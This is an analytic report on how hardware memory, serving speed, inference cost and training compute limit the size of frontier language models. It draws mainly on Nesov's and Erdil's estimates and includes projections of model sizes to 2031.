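Nesov found that hardware constrained model size most in 2024. A compute-optimal model would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, more than three times what either kind of eight-chip server could run at the target speed. It would have run at about 40 tokens per second by the same formula. Developers could accept that speed or train a smaller model.

By then, a lower speed had become harder to accept. GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters are also above the ceiling for 2023, but Nesov notes that long reasoning was not yet a concern. When a model writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, cutting the speed from 80 to 40 tokens per second lengthens the wait from about four minutes to more than eight. Slow output also delays reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate every attempt.

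GPT-4.5 may have had the same problem in early 2025. Nesov guesses that it had close to the 7.2 trillion parameters in the table, and OpenAI released it before the GB200 racks that suited it were available. With newer B200 chips, it would have needed five eight-chip servers and generated at most 44 tokens per second.

The hardware limit only partly explains why leading models shrank in 2024. Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far below a ceiling of 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters. Either cost and demand pushed sizes down further than memory required, or the two models were sparser, and so larger in total, than the estimates assume.

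In 2026 the limit is much looser. A model with 10 trillion parameters fills just over a third of one GB200 rack. On these figures, memory limits how sparse a model can be before it limits anything else. With the same training compute and a ratio of 30, the formula from the previous section gives about 28 trillion total parameters, slightly above the ceilings for both GB200 and GB300. Nesov finds the same for 2027, when a ratio of 30 would require 96 trillion parameters and Rubin racks could serve 83 trillion.

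Anthropic's disclosure in December suggests that its models are even further below the memory limit. A model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations would have about 3 trillion total parameters at a ratio of 8, or 8 trillion at 30. A single GB200 rack could serve either at the target speed. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, as Kaplan says, memory probably isn't limiting their size.

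### Which systems have shipped

Nesov dates each ceiling to about a year after the hardware first appears, because a company needs many racks before it can offer a large model to all its users. The 2027 figure depends on Rubin, which seems to be on schedule. NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that its 72-chip Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion of sales in the product's first quarter, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. According to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius have racks running.

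The 2028 figure is much less certain. It depends on Kyber, a new rack that Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra chips. Nvidia said at its 2026 conference that the chips would arrive from the second half of 2027, with up to 144 in one system (Heise online, *Kyber Rack*). In July, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed Kyber would not ship until 2028, more than a year late. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact" but didn't say whether it meant the original one. In November its finance chief again said the roadmap was on track.

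Nvidia may also have changed the chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says that Nvidia scrapped the more powerful version of Rubin Ultra and a rack design called NVL72x2. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* says that a version with four compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) was cancelled because of problems joining the parts into one package. Wccftech repeats a rumour that the chip will have two dies instead.

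Nesov's figure of 110 terabytes per rack assumes chips with four dies, so a two-die chip would probably have half the memory. A Kyber rack of 144 two-die chips would hold about 55 terabytes, and four racks could serve a model with about 220 trillion parameters, slightly below Nesov's forecast of 240 trillion. If Nvidia sold the chips only in 72-chip racks, the limit would be about 110 trillion. Nesov's finding that pretraining compute rather than memory limits models from 2028 onwards therefore depends on hardware that may arrive late or in a weaker form.

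Nvidia has also announced larger systems that would avoid the slow links between racks. SemiAnalysis describes two, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152, that use optical connections to join several racks into one scale-up system. But The Decoder reports that a key interconnect technology won't arrive until the generation after next.

### How much the ceiling depends on its assumptions

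The ceiling on total size depends heavily on the speed a provider will accept and the efficiency it can reach. The table below shows the ceiling recalculated under different assumptions. These calculations also assume that a provider can fill the last system in a pipeline only partly, which raises Nesov's figures slightly.

| Assumption | H100 | H200 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
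| Nesov's assumptions | 1.8 | 1.7 | 29 | 22 | 99 |
| Twofold gain from predicting several tokens | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15 | 8 | 59 |
| 40 tokens per second | 4.2 | 4.5 | 73 | 66 | 220 |
| 8 bits per parameter | 0.9 | 0.8 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Three-quarters of the stated bandwidth | 1.2 | 1.0 | 19 | 12 | 69 |

*Ceilings in trillions of total parameters.*

The threefold gain is probably optimistic. Erdil modelled a related method, speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them. When the large model accepted 80 per cent of the predictions, speed at a given cost rose by 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and doubled for Llama 3.1 405B. If the gain is twofold instead of threefold, the ceiling for the eight-chip servers and the GB200 falls by roughly half. Erdil also assumes that chips sustain only 75 per cent of their stated memory bandwidth, while Nesov makes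 no such allowance.

The number format matters about as much. Storing each parameter in eight bits instead of four doubles both the space and the reading time, so it halves the limit on total parameters. Nesov thinks very large models may need eight bits. At that precision, a model with 10 trillion parameters would still fit under the limit for a pipeline of two GB200 racks.

If several of these assumptions fail at once, even 10 trillion parameters could be too many for GB200 racks to serve at 80 tokens per second. Halving the speed would more than offset the failure of any one assumption. The ceiling therefore depends on how slow a speed the developer will accept, and a developer who thought a much larger model was worth the wait could still serve it.

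Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a short summary of Erdil's paper, argues that memory space seldom limits efficient systems. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all its HBM, so at more than 42 passes per second it can't read everything it stores in each pass. At those speeds more memory wouldn't help, and a pipeline is generally inefficient. This is consistent with Nesov's calculation, where 80 tokens per second requires only 27 passes per second because each pass produces three tokens. Pipelines are useful at that speed but of little use for a much faster service.

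### Spreading experts across servers

The most serious objection is that DeepSeek did not follow the rule that a layer's experts must stay within one scale-up system. In its published design for V3, the smallest unit for producing output has 320 chips in 40 servers joined by ordinary network links. With 80 gigabytes per chip, the unit has 25.6 terabytes of HBM, almost twice as much as a GB200 rack. Half of that memory would hold about 26 trillion four-bit parameters, though V3 has only about 700 billion.

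Erdil explains that this can work because a token goes only to its few active experts, however many chips hold the others. Once there are more chips than active experts, adding chips hardly increases the traffic per token, although more of that traffic uses slower links. In Erdil's model, the best arrangement for serving DeepSeek-V3 on H100s uses 54 chips, or about seven servers.

In Erdil's theoretical model, the best arrangement for GPT-4's reported design at 16 bits per parameter uses 100 chips and produces 61 tokens per second. A pipeline of eight-chip servers would take about 136 milliseconds to read the same parameters, which would limit it to 22 tokens per second even with Nesov's threefold gain. If Erdil's model is right, a provider with small servers can go well beyond Nesov's ceiling.

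The disagreement is largely about how long each exchange between servers takes. A model with 60 layers needs 120 exchanges per pass. At 50 microseconds each, they add 6 milliseconds, which is tolerable. At one millisecond each, they add 120 milliseconds, more than three times Nesov's limit for the whole pass. Erdil took a formula from Nvidia's communication software that gives a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds, plus about 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of servers. The formula describes a different kind of exchange, but it supports the lower figure. If a crossing between racks takes a few milliseconds, as Pope guesses, the arrangement would be unworkable.

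Nesov accepts that experts can be spread more widely but doubts that output would stay fast enough for the largest models, such as one with more than 400 trillion parameters in 2028. Spreading them would also require design choices that Nesov thinks wouldn't be workable in the largest models. Adding total parameters helps little once a model is already very sparse, so Nesov doesn't expect developers to accept serious drawbacks to add more.

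In reply to this objection, Nesov also restated the forecast as closer to a minimum than a ceiling, which is a weaker claim. Most of the cost of serving a model comes from active parameters and the KV cache, so a developer has little reason to keep total parameters far below the number that starts to cause trouble. This assumes that the developer has enough compute and data to train the larger model well.

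### Google's larger systems

Google has built large scale-up systems for much longer than Nvidia. Its Ironwood chips, a 2025 version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), come in groups of 256 or up to 9,216. A 256-chip group has about 50 terabytes of HBM, and each chip takes about 26 milliseconds to read all of its memory. Under Nesov's formula, the group can therefore serve a model of up to about 50 trillion parameters, roughly twice the limit for Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

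The comparison is rough because Google connects its chips in a grid instead of through central switches. A message between distant chips must pass through several others, which makes the traffic of a mixture-of-experts model harder to handle in a large group. But these systems still have the memory, and both Google and Anthropic can use them.

In late 2025 Nesov predicted that this would give the two companies an advantage. OpenAI would have to keep a smaller model as its main product until it had enough 72-chip racks, around the middle or end of 2026. A company with fewer customers, such as xAI, could offer a large model sooner because it would need fewer racks.

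Outside estimates don't clearly support the prediction. Li's method gives a larger size for GPT-5.5 than for Claude Opus 4.7, with or without the corrections. If GPT-5.5 is larger, the reason may be that OpenAI had enough new racks by then. But the estimates are too uncertain to show which model is larger, let alone whether memory explains the difference.

### Larger models slow down gradually

Even with unlimited money, a provider can't make a large model as fast as a small one. Erdil explains this with a simple model of a dense network split across many chips. Adding chips reduces the time each chip spends reading parameters but increases the time they spend exchanging results, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of chips. Beyond some point, more chips make the system slower. On H100s, Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 26 chips, with a top speed of 234 tokens per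 second, and GPT-4's reported design reaches it at about 173 chips, with a top speed of 56 tokens per second.

When the best number of chips is large, the shortest possible time per token is about

3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop)^(2/3) × (bytes of parameters / bandwidth)^(1/3)

The number of layers in dense models tends to grow as the fourth root of the number of parameters, N. The first factor therefore grows as N^(1/6) and the second as N^(1/3), so the time per token grows as the square root of N. A model 10 times as large takes about 3.2 times as long per token. Doubling the memory bandwidth makes a model only 26 per cent faster, because network delays take up much of the time.

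Measurements of dense models fit the square-root rule well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Based on a speed of 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicts 135 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 56 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Erdil found that leading providers had reached similar speeds.

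The simple model covers only dense designs and short conversations, so it can't give the speed of a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters. It does show that speed sets no sharp upper limit on size. Each increase in size makes output somewhat slower, and whether the slowdown is acceptable depends on how much better the larger model is.

### What eight-chip servers mean for Chinese developers

Nesov thinks Chinese developers design for hardware suited to trillion-parameter models, which is the eight-chip server. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 takes up a little less than half of an H200 server's memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. This is above the ceilings of 1.1 and 1.3 trillion in Nesov's calculation, but just below the 1.7 or 1.8 trillion that the same formula allows when a pipeline's last server is only partly full. On two H200 servers, a pass would take about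 36 milliseconds.

The match is only limited evidence that server memory set V4 Pro's size. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many servers, so the memory of a single server may not have limited its successor. Training compute alone could also explain the size. If V4 Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, as Thompson's count of its tokens implies, Nesov's compute-optimal rule gives 0.9 trillion total parameters at a sparsity ratio of 8 and 2.5 trillion at 30. V4 Pro's actual 1.6 trillion lies between the two. A developer with that compute budget might have chosen a similar size even if it had many 72-chip racks.

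## The cost of use, and the size it favours

Nesov estimates that Nvidia's current racks can hold models larger than today's, but a developer also has to pay for the chips' time. A larger model uses more of that time per token, and a popular model keeps producing tokens for months after training ends. This favours a smaller model trained on more text. People disagree about how much smaller, and Nesov argues that even models far larger than today's would be affordable.

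### The cheapest way to reach a given quality

The loss formula in the section on training budgets has a size penalty, A/N^a for N parameters, and a data penalty, B/D^b for D training tokens. It is enough to work out the trade-off between model size and training data. Suppose a developer wants to reach a fixed loss at the lowest cost, and that all costs after pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for use, are proportional to N.

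A model that is 1 per cent larger then raises both the pretraining cost and the later costs by 1 per cent. Its size penalty falls by a per cent of itself, so the developer can let the data penalty rise by the same amount and still reach the target. Each 1 per cent cut in tokens raises the data penalty by b per cent of itself. The developer can therefore cut tokens, and with them the pretraining cost, by (a × A/N^a) / (b × B/D^b) per cent. At the cheapest size the extra cost and the saving cancel:

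1 + later costs / pretraining cost = (a × A/N^a) / (b × B/D^b)

With no later costs, the right-hand side equals 1, which is the condition for the compute-optimal size. As later costs grow, the best model has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, so it has fewer parameters and more training tokens. Sardana and colleagues proved that the equations have no general exact solution for a given level of demand, so they solved them numerically, but the solution follows directly if the ratio of the two costs is known. The table uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. It compares the cheapest model with a compute-optimal one that has the same loss and amount of use.

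| Later costs ÷ pretraining cost | Size, relative to compute-optimal | Training tokens, relative | Saving on all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.1 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 6.9 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 21 | 70% |

Use grows 27-fold from the second row of this table to the last, but the best size falls by only about half. A model smaller than about 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size can't reach the same loss with any amount of text, because its size penalty alone is too large. With the constants published in 2022, this minimum is about 10 per cent.

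Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to test whether real models stop improving well before the formula predicts. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much extra text helped in longer runs. The savings in the table are probably somewhat optimistic for the same reason.

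Counting operations understates the cost of use, because chips often work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. For a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters that will process 5 trillion tokens in use, Sardana and colleagues found that the equivalent with the fewest operations has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 16 per cent fewer operations. When they assumed that chips reach 50 per cent of peak speed in training and only 1 per cent in generation, the cheapest equivalent had 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 12.1 trillion tokens (1,400 per parameter), and cost 58 per cent less. One per cent is very pessimistic for a busy service that handles thousands of conversations at once, so the best size for such a service probably lies between 8.6 and 16.4 billion parameters.

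Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, object that this method is impractical because nobody knows a model's lifetime use in advance. They also found that parameter count is only a rough guide to cost. They changed the width of a 3-billion-parameter model and the share of its parameters in attention, and it generated up to 42 per cent more tokens per second than Llama 3.2 of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. In their tests, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters ran faster than Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. A developer can therefore offset part of the extra cost of running a larger model by changing its architecture.

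### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Models that reason at length, or try a problem several times, use far more tokens per question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked which model a developer should train if it will make several attempts at each question. They gave every model the same number of operations at run time, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right.

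The experiments used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, each model had a budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ operations per token at run time, which allowed 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only one by a model with 901 million. The small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It scored 58 per cent on a set of simple arithmetic problems, against 18 per cent for the best model trained on close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Small, overtrained models did best on all eight tasks, and still did best after further training on the three tasks that had training sets.

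However, the scoring favours small models. Outside a test, someone has to pick the correct answer from 27 attempts, which is easy for code with automatic checks and hard for an essay. On three of the eight tasks, even the winner scored below 2 per cent. All the models were far too small for the problems that people give to frontier systems.

Erdil expected the advantage to reverse as budgets grow. A small model may do better when each question gets little computation, but on a long task it may lose track of what it is doing or miss patterns that a larger model would notice, so extra attempts help it less. Roberts and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out because they didn't include long tasks.

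A model that costs more per token can be cheaper per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so the comparison shows only that price per token is a poor measure of what a customer pays for a result.

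Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the cost of use will keep rising. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that 100 times more computation at run time improves results as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, future gains would come mostly from longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use the model. Epoch AI replied that these charts contain few points and that the cost of any fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. If Ord is right, the later costs in the condition above will grow relative to the cost of pretraining. That would favour smaller models unless larger ones can reason in far fewer tokens.

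### Pope's three equal costs

Reiner Pope gave Patel a quick way to estimate how far developers overtrain. Pope said that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. He therefore assumed that pretraining, reinforcement learning and use each take a third of the computing bill. All three costs are proportional to the number of active parameters, so that number cancels, leaving an equation in tokens. After allowing for generation being less efficient, he found that the number of tokens used in pretraining should roughly equal the number the model processes for customers.

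Pope guessed that one leading model handles 50 million tokens per second and stays in service for two months, for a total of somewhat more than 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard a rumour of 150 trillion for pretraining. Pope then guessed that the model has 100 billion active parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give only 2 trillion training tokens for that size, so the model would be overtrained about 100-fold.

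When two costs follow power laws, their sum is lowest where they are equal only if one rises as steeply as the other falls. Here the best ratio of later costs to pretraining depends on demand, but it changes slowly, from 1 to 4 over a 27-fold range of demand, so an equal split is a reasonable first guess for a popular model.

If the three costs are equal, later costs are twice the pretraining cost, so the right-hand side of the condition equals 3. The table shows how many more tokens per parameter this implies than compute-optimal training, first for the same pretraining budget and then, as in Pope's comparison, for the same model size.

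| Constants | Increase, same pretraining budget | Increase, same size | Tokens for 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 22-fold | 20-fold | 36 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 35-fold | 49-fold | 315 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues, with very long runs | 187-fold | 97-fold | 21 trillion |

The last row doesn't confirm Pope's figure, although it seems to, because its constants give a compute-optimal ratio of only about 2 tokens per parameter at this size. A 97-fold increase therefore makes about 210, or ten times the usual 20. The most reliable constants, in the first row, imply 36 trillion tokens. A sparse model would need perhaps two or three times as many by Abnar and colleagues' formula, or 70 to 110 trillion. Pope's 200 trillion is therefore probably too high for a model of that size, though by less than the first row suggests.

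The split of spending between pretraining, reinforcement learning and use matters more than Pope thought. Patel suggested that use might take half and the two kinds of training a quarter each, and Pope replied that this made little difference. With the refitted constants, Patel's split raises the increase from 20-fold to 44-fold. SemiAnalysis reported after the release of OpenAI's o3 that developers were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. If the cost of reinforcement learning were negligible and pretraining and use cost the same, the increase would be only about 7-fold. Pope also noted that a developer might discard a disappointing model before anyone uses it, which is a reason to plan for less use and overtrain less.

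Pope's numbers also give a higher training compute than the one relevant disclosure. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, while Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10²⁶, including reinforcement learning.

Because the parameters cancel, the rule can't give a model's size without a budget or a required quality. Suppose a developer splits 10²⁶ operations equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the refitted constants, the compute-optimal dense model for 5 × 10²⁵ operations has about 710 billion parameters. If use takes as much compute again, the best model has about 150 billion parameters and trains on 54 trillion tokens. Accounting for use can therefore make the best model nearly five times smaller on the same pretraining budget. With 100 times the budget and the same split,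 the best model would still be about ten times as large.

### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Demand for AI grew suddenly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 the next March. Erdil argues that until then developers had chosen model sizes mainly to save training compute, and that overtraining became worthwhile once use made up a large part of developers' costs. Meta's Llama models show the change. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, raising the number of tokens per parameter from 29 to 214.

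If the size estimates are right, overtraining can't explain the whole fall in size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, nine times Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. With the refitted constants, no amount of overtraining would by itself let a model match a compute-optimal one nine times its size, and GPT-4o was better than GPT-4. Either GPT-4 was larger than it needed to be for its quality, or OpenAI had found better data and training methods. Erdil may also have underestimated GPT-4o's total size.

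Distillation is one such method. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, using either text the larger model generated or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. Those probabilities hold more information than the single token that comes next in a document. Erdil thought it likely that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed it.

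Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an Apple study of distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The researchers wanted the quality of small, overtrained models at a lower training cost. Distillation doesn't always provide this, and in some cases the study's results favour training the small model directly. The cost of the large model, or teacher, is easiest to justify if the developer wanted a large model anyway or can use it to train several smaller ones.

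Distillation therefore makes it more attractive to sell small models and more useful to own large ones. It probably has limits. Epoch AI expects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent, however it is distilled. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

### GPT-4.5, a large model that customers could buy

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, and the reasoning model o1 at $15 and $60. According to The Decoder, OpenAI attributed the price to the model's size and computing needs, said the model wasn't a replacement for GPT-4o, and warned that it might not stay available to developers.

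OpenAI announced the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 Preview on 14 April, less than seven weeks after its release. According to a notice that a user copied into a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company had to balance existing models against work on the next ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 instead, each of which cost $2 per million input tokens. A user in the same thread paraphrased a message from OpenAI's Kevin Weil as "we need those GPUs back", which fits the notice.

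Techzine reports that GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at writing and persuasion, though it didn't lead on several benchmarks. Some forum users argued that GPT-5 couldn't replace GPT-4.5 for writing. But GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for output and 30 times as much for input, and most customers didn't need the improvement.

The episode is weaker evidence against large models than it seems, because GPT-4.5 had two handicaps besides its size. The 72-chip racks that suited it weren't ready, so OpenAI served it on eight-chip servers. By Nesov's account, those servers also made reinforcement learning impractical for such a large model, at a time when that training was producing the largest gains. Customers were therefore comparing a large model without reinforcement learning to smaller models, like o1, that had it.

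Data may have been a third problem. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood, quotes OpenAI staff saying that with this model they became "much more data bound" in some areas. A developer short of text can't overtrain as much, so its model costs more to use.

### Nesov's case that much larger models would pay

Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5. The output price is a third of GPT-4.5's. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, and calculates that Anthropic could serve a model of that size for about $0.79 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens.

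A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process input tokens. A million tokens take 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸, operations. A chip in Nvidia's GB300 rack can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Nesov assumes it reaches 60 per cent of that. Processing the tokens then takes 0.24 chip-hours, which costs $0.79 at a rental price of $3.30 per chip-hour.

For output tokens, the limit is reading from memory, and the main unknown is the size of the KV cache. Nesov assumes that each token of context takes up

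0.2 bytes × √(active parameters)

because the cache consists of vectors whose length should grow with the model's width, and width grows roughly as the square root of active parameters. For 1.3 trillion active parameters this gives 230 kilobytes per token, or 115 gigabytes for a conversation of 500,000 tokens.

The rack has about 21 terabytes of memory. At eight bits each, the parameters fill about half, and the rest holds the caches of 87 such conversations. Each pass reads a conversation's own 115 gigabytes of cache, and its share of reading the parameters adds another 115 gigabytes. If each pass yields three tokens per conversation, a million tokens need 333,000 passes and 77 million gigabytes of reading. At 70 per cent of the chip's stated bandwidth, that takes 3.8 chip-hours, which cost $12.50.

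Customers mostly pay for input. Nesov assumes that 98 per cent of tokens are input, based on traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. He also assumes that 80 to 95 per cent of input tokens repeat earlier input. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for these repeated tokens, and Nesov's calculation assumes that they cost Anthropic nothing. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the chips, is then 88 to 89 per cent.

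The same method gives costs of $2.50 and $46 for the 240-trillion-parameter model that Nesov forecasts for 2028. The model has six times the active parameters, but under the square-root rule its cache per token is only 2.5 times as large, and newer chips offset much of the remaining increase in cost. Prices of $14 and $70 would leave a margin of about 70 per cent. For 2031 Nesov describes a 1,400-trillion-parameter model at $30 and $150, and the second price matches that of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Nesov accepts that cheaper tiers will use overtrained and distilled models but sees no economic reason to avoid serving the largest ones.

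### How well the calculation holds up

The cache rule is the least certain step in estimating output cost. Nesov chose 0.2 from a wide range among open-weight models, including about 0.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.12 to 0.19 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Output cost is nearly proportional to this number, since smaller caches also let more conversations share the cost of reading the parameters. Output would cost about $25 with Llama's figure and little more than $1 with DeepSeek's. Nesov suspects that DeepSeek gave up some quality to make its cache that small.

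The assumed efficiency was probably too high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared its own model of serving costs with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The model matched the runs best with efficiency set at 65 per cent for arithmetic and 30 per cent for memory bandwidth. The second figure includes time the chips spend sending data to one another. Nesov also cut the assumed figure to between 30 and 40 per cent in a December revision, in the discussion that backslashN started.

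That agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI's estimate is stronger because it measured efficiency on a known model, while Nesov inferred efficiency from Anthropic's supposed margin. A margin can't confirm a cost calculation that uses it as an input.

The table recalculates the margins with Epoch AI's two efficiencies and Nesov's other assumptions. The ranges cover different shares of repeated input.

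| Model, with Nesov's guess at its size | Output cost per million tokens | Output price | Overall margin, Nesov | Overall margin, lower efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 10 trillion | $29 instead of $12.50 | $50 | 88–89% | 74–81% |
| 2028 model, 240 trillion | $107 instead of $46 | $70 | about 70% | 33–50% |

The 10-trillion-parameter model still earns a good margin. For 2028, each output token would sell for less than it costs to produce, and the developer would depend on customers who send many input tokens for each output token they receive. The developer could raise the price, but a cost calculation can't determine whether enough customers would pay it.

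Even a correct margin wouldn't be enough to work out the model's size from its price, because either a smaller model or better hardware could explain a lower price. Anthropic cut the price of Opus from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25 with version 4.5, which also ran faster. One reader of Nesov's calculation took this as a sign of a much smaller model. Nesov thinks the model stayed the same size and Anthropic moved it to better hardware, Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra.

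### When chips are scarce

Nesov calculates costs from long-term rental prices, which understate what chips are worth to a company that can't get enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens has been growing roughly tenfold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated about 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 in short conversations, or 500 million in very long ones. Epoch AI put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

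Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs about 40 times as much arithmetic per token, so the same chips would produce perhaps 500 million tokens per second, even in short conversations. That is near the low end of estimated demand. The chips of 2025 could not have served a model of this size to everyone, whatever the profit margin on each token.

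Rental prices already reflect some of the strain. The three-year rental price of a GB300 chip has risen from about $3.30 to $3.96 an hour. Nesov also notes that SpaceX has sold computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at 2.6 to 4 times the usual long-term price. On Epoch AI's efficiency figures, if Anthropic had to serve Mythos 5 entirely at those rates, its margin would fall to between 50 per cent and slightly below zero.

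Expensive memory is a particular problem for models with many total parameters, because those parameters occupy HBM even when idle. The analyst Dylan Patel has claimed that the largest cloud companies spend half their capital budgets on memory. Nesov calculates that reading parameters, rather than caches, accounts for half the cost of each output token for Mythos 5 and more than four-fifths for the 2028 model.

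Chip scarcity can also favour larger models. A company short of chips should use them where each hour earns the most, and customers may pay enough extra for a better model. By Nesov's original estimates, Anthropic earned about $6 per dollar of chip time serving Opus 4.8 and about $9 serving the larger Mythos 5. Both estimates rest on guessed model sizes, and Mythos 5 would keep its advantage only as long as enough customers accepted twice the price.

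Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise prices for the best models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's range may already be divided this way. Nesov thinks Opus 5 is probably overtrained and distilled from Mythos 5. If so, Mythos 5 recovers part of its cost by improving a smaller model that sells at half the price. The cost of use would then determine the size of the model most people use, while the size of the largest model would depend more on what the developer can afford to train.

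## How training compute, networks and power limit growth

A model's compute-optimal size grows as the square root of its training compute, so ten times the compute supports only about 3.2 times the active parameters.

### From a power supply to a model size

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's peak operations per second, times the share of that peak reached in practice (utilization), times the length of the run in seconds.

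Nesov's 2027 model shows how this works. Nesov assumes that the developer has 1 gigawatt of power for the computing equipment in its largest pretraining run. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, plus perhaps a tenth more for networking, so a gigawatt runs about 5,000 to 6,500 racks. Each rack has 144 compute dies. That makes 730,000 to 930,000 dies, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 800,000. Each die can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilization for three months, the run takes

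800,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds = 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations

Nesov rounds this to 6 × 10²⁷. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the best model for that budget has 2.9 trillion active parameters.

Doubling the power would raise the best size by only 41 per cent, and so would extending the run to six months. The number format matters about as much. These dies work at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, which lowers the best size by 29 per cent. On Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, the difference in speed is 4.4-fold, so staying with 16-bit training would cut the best size by more than half.

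### The projection to 2031

In mid-2026 Nesov repeated this calculation for each year to 2031. The third column gives the power Nesov expects a leading developer to have for all purposes at the end of the previous year.

| Model year | Power for the largest run | Developer's total power | Operations | Active parameters, trillions | Total parameters, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1–2 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 |
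| 2027 | 1 GW | 3–4 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 10 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 17 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 28 GW | 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 40 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 |

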